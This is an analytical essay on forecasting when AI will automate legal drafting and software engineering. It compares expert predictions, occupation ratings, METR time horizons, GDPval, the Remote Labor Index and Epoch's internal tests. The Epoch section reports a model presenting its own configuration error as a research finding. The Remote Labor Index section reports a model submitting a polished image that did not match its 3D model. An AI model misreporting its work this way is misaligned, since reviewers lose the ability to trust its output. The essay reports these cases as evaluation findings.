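Richard Susskind, a British writer on the future of legal work, predicted in *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013) that legal institutions and lawyers would change more in the next two decades than in the previous two centuries. He based this partly on Kurzweil's forecast that by 2050 an average desktop computer would have more processing power than all of humanity. Susskind thought that lawyers who expected this should rethink how they worked. But a law firm can't predict from processing power how many errors a machine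 will make in a contract.

Susskind also broke litigation into smaller tasks, such as document review, legal research, negotiation and advocacy, and argued that cheaper workers or machines could take over many of them one at a time. This argument suits the question better than his other one because forecasters can test it on individual tasks, though his two-decade deadline applies to the profession as a whole.

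Benjamin Alarie, a law professor in Toronto, made a more ambitious claim in *The Path of the Law* (2016). He argued that much more data and much better methods of inference would eventually make legal uncertainty obsolete, a state he called the legal singularity. People would still dispute the facts, but once they agreed on them, they would rarely dispute what the law required. Alarie had worked on one legal task himself as a co-founder of Blue J, whose software predicts how courts will decide tax questions. Success at that task is some evidence for his claim, but it is less useful for forecasts about contract drafting, which requires a lawyer to anticipate disputes that no court has yet considered.

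Tests of legal work have covered a mixture of tasks:

- In 2018 the company LawGeex compared its software with 20 lawyers on finding problems in five confidentiality agreements. The software was 94 percent accurate and the lawyers averaged 85 percent.
- In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Eric Martínez later estimated that it was nearer the 48th percentile among people who had passed, and the 15th on the essays.
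- In a randomised trial that same year, Jonathan Choi and colleagues gave law students four tasks with or without GPT-4. The students drafted a contract in about a third less time with it, but the quality of work across the four tasks improved only slightly and inconsistently.

The work on confidentiality agreements was closest to a real professional task, but the agreements were short and standard, and the software did nothing else. The bar exam covers much more law but doesn't involve a client's documents.

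Harvey LAB-AA, a newer test described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), is closer to an associate's work. The model gets a detailed brief, has to find the relevant facts across several documents and must produce work that meets every requirement. On the main measure, one material error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score for the assignment to zero. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, and that a version configured for lawyers did better still. This is clear progress on a measure that penalises rare, serious mistakes, but the ratio doesn't give the pass rate. Doubling from 10 to 20 percent would leave lawyers redoing most of the work, while doubling from 45 to 90 percent would leave them mainly checking it.

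### Software engineering

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. Unlike Hinton, he ran a company whose models were already writing code, so he could observe their share increasing.

He was still too early. Fourteen months later, AI wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved, and Anthropic probably uses AI more heavily than most companies. But his forecast was off by only months at his own company, whereas Susskind's and Alarie's claims can't be scored that precisely.

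Amodei's prediction was about code, and engineers do much more than write it. The results of direct tests of their work have changed quickly. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI slowed experienced developers down, while METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed them up materially. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of their own working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so changing the model alone made them about 1.8 times faster.

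Agents can also do large projects with little help. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with its own drivers, windows and installer. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on FrontierSWE v2, a test of coding agents, compared with 56.3 percent for Fable 5.1.

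Software development, unlike radiology, shows early signs of an effect on jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that US employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. AI may be only part of the reason, because the peak came at the end of a hiring boom and well before AI agents could do much of the work.

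### Frey and Osborne's ratings

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne tried to rate every occupation separately in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine measures of how much each job depends on dexterity, originality and social skills, and applied it to 702 US occupations. They estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within a decade or two.

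| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.4% |
| Lawyers | 3.5% |
| Developers of software applications | 4.2% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Drivers of heavy trucks | 79% |
| Retail salespeople | 92% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% |

The ratings are more specific than a general forecast, but they still rest on judgement. Nobody tested a machine on a paralegal's work to get the 94 percent rating. The ratings relied on the assumption that originality and social skills would hold automation back, but AI then improved fastest at writing and programming. Someone who used them in 2013 to choose a career safe from AI might have picked software development over truck driving, but by 2026 AI was far better at writing software than at most physical work.

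The ratings could still prove right, because the two decades they cover run to 2033 and lawyers and developers still have jobs. The 47 percent is an estimate of what would become technically possible, although people often quote it as a forecast of unemployment.

The unit of analysis also made a large difference. Melanie Arntz and colleagues (2016) argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, many of which are hard to automate. Using workers' reports of their own tasks, they estimated that only 9 percent of jobs in 21 rich countries were at high risk of automation.

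### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizons come from tests instead of ratings. METR has people with the relevant skills complete software tasks and records how long they take. Where it has no such measurement, it estimates the time. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b measures how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the AI runs, so an agent may finish in minutes a task that takes a person ten hours.

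The steepness of the curve matters a great deal to an employer. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50 percent success but only one hour at 80 percent, which implies a b of about 0.53. On the fitted curve, the model would succeed on 33 percent of 56-hour tasks and on only 94 percent of five-minute tasks.

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Since 2024 it has doubled about every four months, or grown about eightfold a year. Even people who follow the measurements closely have underestimated this growth. In January, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80 percent chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out weeks later, and she put its horizon at about 12 hours when she reviewed the forecast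 on Planned Obsolescence.

By then the test had few difficult tasks left. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, and METR describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. As a result, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Todd estimated that the next model, Mythos, would reach about 40 hours, longer than the longest task in the set, at 30 hours. He therefore suggested watching the 80 percent horizon instead, which he expected to be around six hours. METR measured 3.1 hours, about half his forecast but about three times the figure for a model released two months earlier.

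Multiplying a task's length by a given factor also doesn't always raise its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models' horizons grew through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the rapid growth at the time. It can't explain later growth, because their horizons were already past that range.

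### Horizons in other fields

A model's time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to its horizon on other work. In July 2025 METR estimated horizons from benchmarks in several fields. Horizons were similar in software, competition mathematics and science questions, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. If the horizon is 60 times shorter, a model that can do two-hour programming tasks can do only two-minute tasks when it has to click through an unfamiliar program.

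Such gaps can close quickly. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. The test does not show whether the model could control a real robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The idea of a horizon does not apply to some kinds of work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an attempt to calculate horizons for freelance projects in design, video, audio, data analysis and other fields. AI was no less likely to succeed on the projects that had taken people longer. It could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but it took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't use a horizon measured on software to predict the year in which AI will draft a contract that takes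 a lawyer six hours.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests models on work from 44 occupations, including lawyers and software developers but not radiologists. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals compare the AI's version with a human one without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

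That score rose quickly. Towards AI's *TAI #183* lists 12.4 percent for GPT-4o, 38.8 percent for GPT-5 and 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI released in December 2025. OpenAI has since built a harder version, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, there are 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total. The AI gets the client's brief and files. The automation rate is the share of projects for which human judges decide that a reasonable client would accept the AI's result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

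GPT-5.2 achieved an automation rate of only 2.5 percent on the freelance projects, although it matched or beat professionals in about 71 percent of GDPval comparisons. Both tests use human work as the standard, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks. GDPval's tasks take a person about seven hours on average, come with the necessary context and mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The freelance projects take 29 hours on average and often involve 3D models, animation or sound. In late 2025, either score alone would have given a very distorted idea of how close AI was to doing professional work.

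The freelance score then rose too. When the index came out in October 2025, Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that the best agent, Manus, managed 2.5 percent. The record was 15.8 percent by July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the ranking of November 10:

| Model | Automation rate |
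|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% |

The Center for AI Safety describes the automation rate as doubling every three months. A percentage can't keep doubling, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success, which rose 27-fold in just over a year. If the odds keep growing that fast, the automation rate will reach 90 percent in about August 2027. Without Fable 5.2, whose score is almost twice that of any other model, the same calculation gives May 2028. Both dates assume that the remaining projects are as easy to automate as the earlier ones were. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the hardest projects have many files that must fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side, and that programming projects also often go wrong.

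The index leaves out conversations with clients, physical work and projects that run for months, so 41 percent of these projects does not amount to 41 percent of remote work. Scoring is also difficult. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed that the picture didn't match it. A profession that relied on AI to check AI's work could overestimate its progress in the same way.

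### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on the regular work of its staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the results against the standards Epoch applies to employees. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average.

Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it. The unmet standards were often the important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An employee who reviewed only the write-up could have missed the mistake.

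Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from its test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that task, which was a small part of somebody's job, without waiting for AI to manage the rest.

The newest models have not changed the overall result. In a November review, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the standard for employees, even though the two in the title have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* rates Fable 5.2 more highly, calling it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. The two assessments are compatible because a model can be better than most experts at most tasks and still fail at some part of nearly every project.

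### One task, dated three ways

The 2023 survey's HLMI forecast sets only minimum chances that machines will be able to do a self-contained programming task that would take a skilled engineer 40 hours. Those minimums are 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047, so the forecast is consistent with machines first being able to do the task at any date from today to 2047, or later.

METR's trend gives a much narrower range:

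wait = doubling time × log₂(40 hours ÷ current horizon)

The table starts from a 50 percent success horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an 80 percent success horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos in April 2026. Both horizons are assumed to double at the same rate.

| Success rate required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | September 2026 | February 2027 |
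| 80% | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |

The starting point is uncertain too. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours, it could already do the task half the time in February 2026. If it was 5.3 hours and the doubling time is seven months, models would reach that level in October 2027. Still, the 50 percent dates span less than two years, compared with more than two decades for the general forecast. The operating system that Fable 5.2 built suggests that AI can already do some tasks longer than 40 hours, but a success rate can't be estimated from one success.

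Evidence from working projects makes these dates look early. METR's tasks have clear goals, and Naam argues that any machine-graded test favours well-defined work. In March, METR found that project maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed automated tests. If that rate still held, an agent with an 80 percent pass rate on 40-hour tasks would produce acceptable work only 40 percent of the time. If maintainers rejected only a fifth, it would do so 64 percent of the time.

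METR's developer trials compare people working with and without AI. They are evidence that AI is already useful to engineers on tasks of this kind, but they don't show when AI could take over the whole task. To find that out, a company could randomly assign real 40-hour tasks to agents or engineers, have reviewers judge the results without knowing who produced them, and count the hours spent fixing the work.

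There is less evidence of this sort for contract drafting. Choi and colleagues' trial supports a date of 2023 for AI that makes drafting faster. Tests of whether AI can do legal work alone have used different tasks and scoring, so forecasters can't combine their results into a trend. A law firm could measure a trend by giving each new model the same 50 past briefs and counting the drafts a partner would sign without changes.
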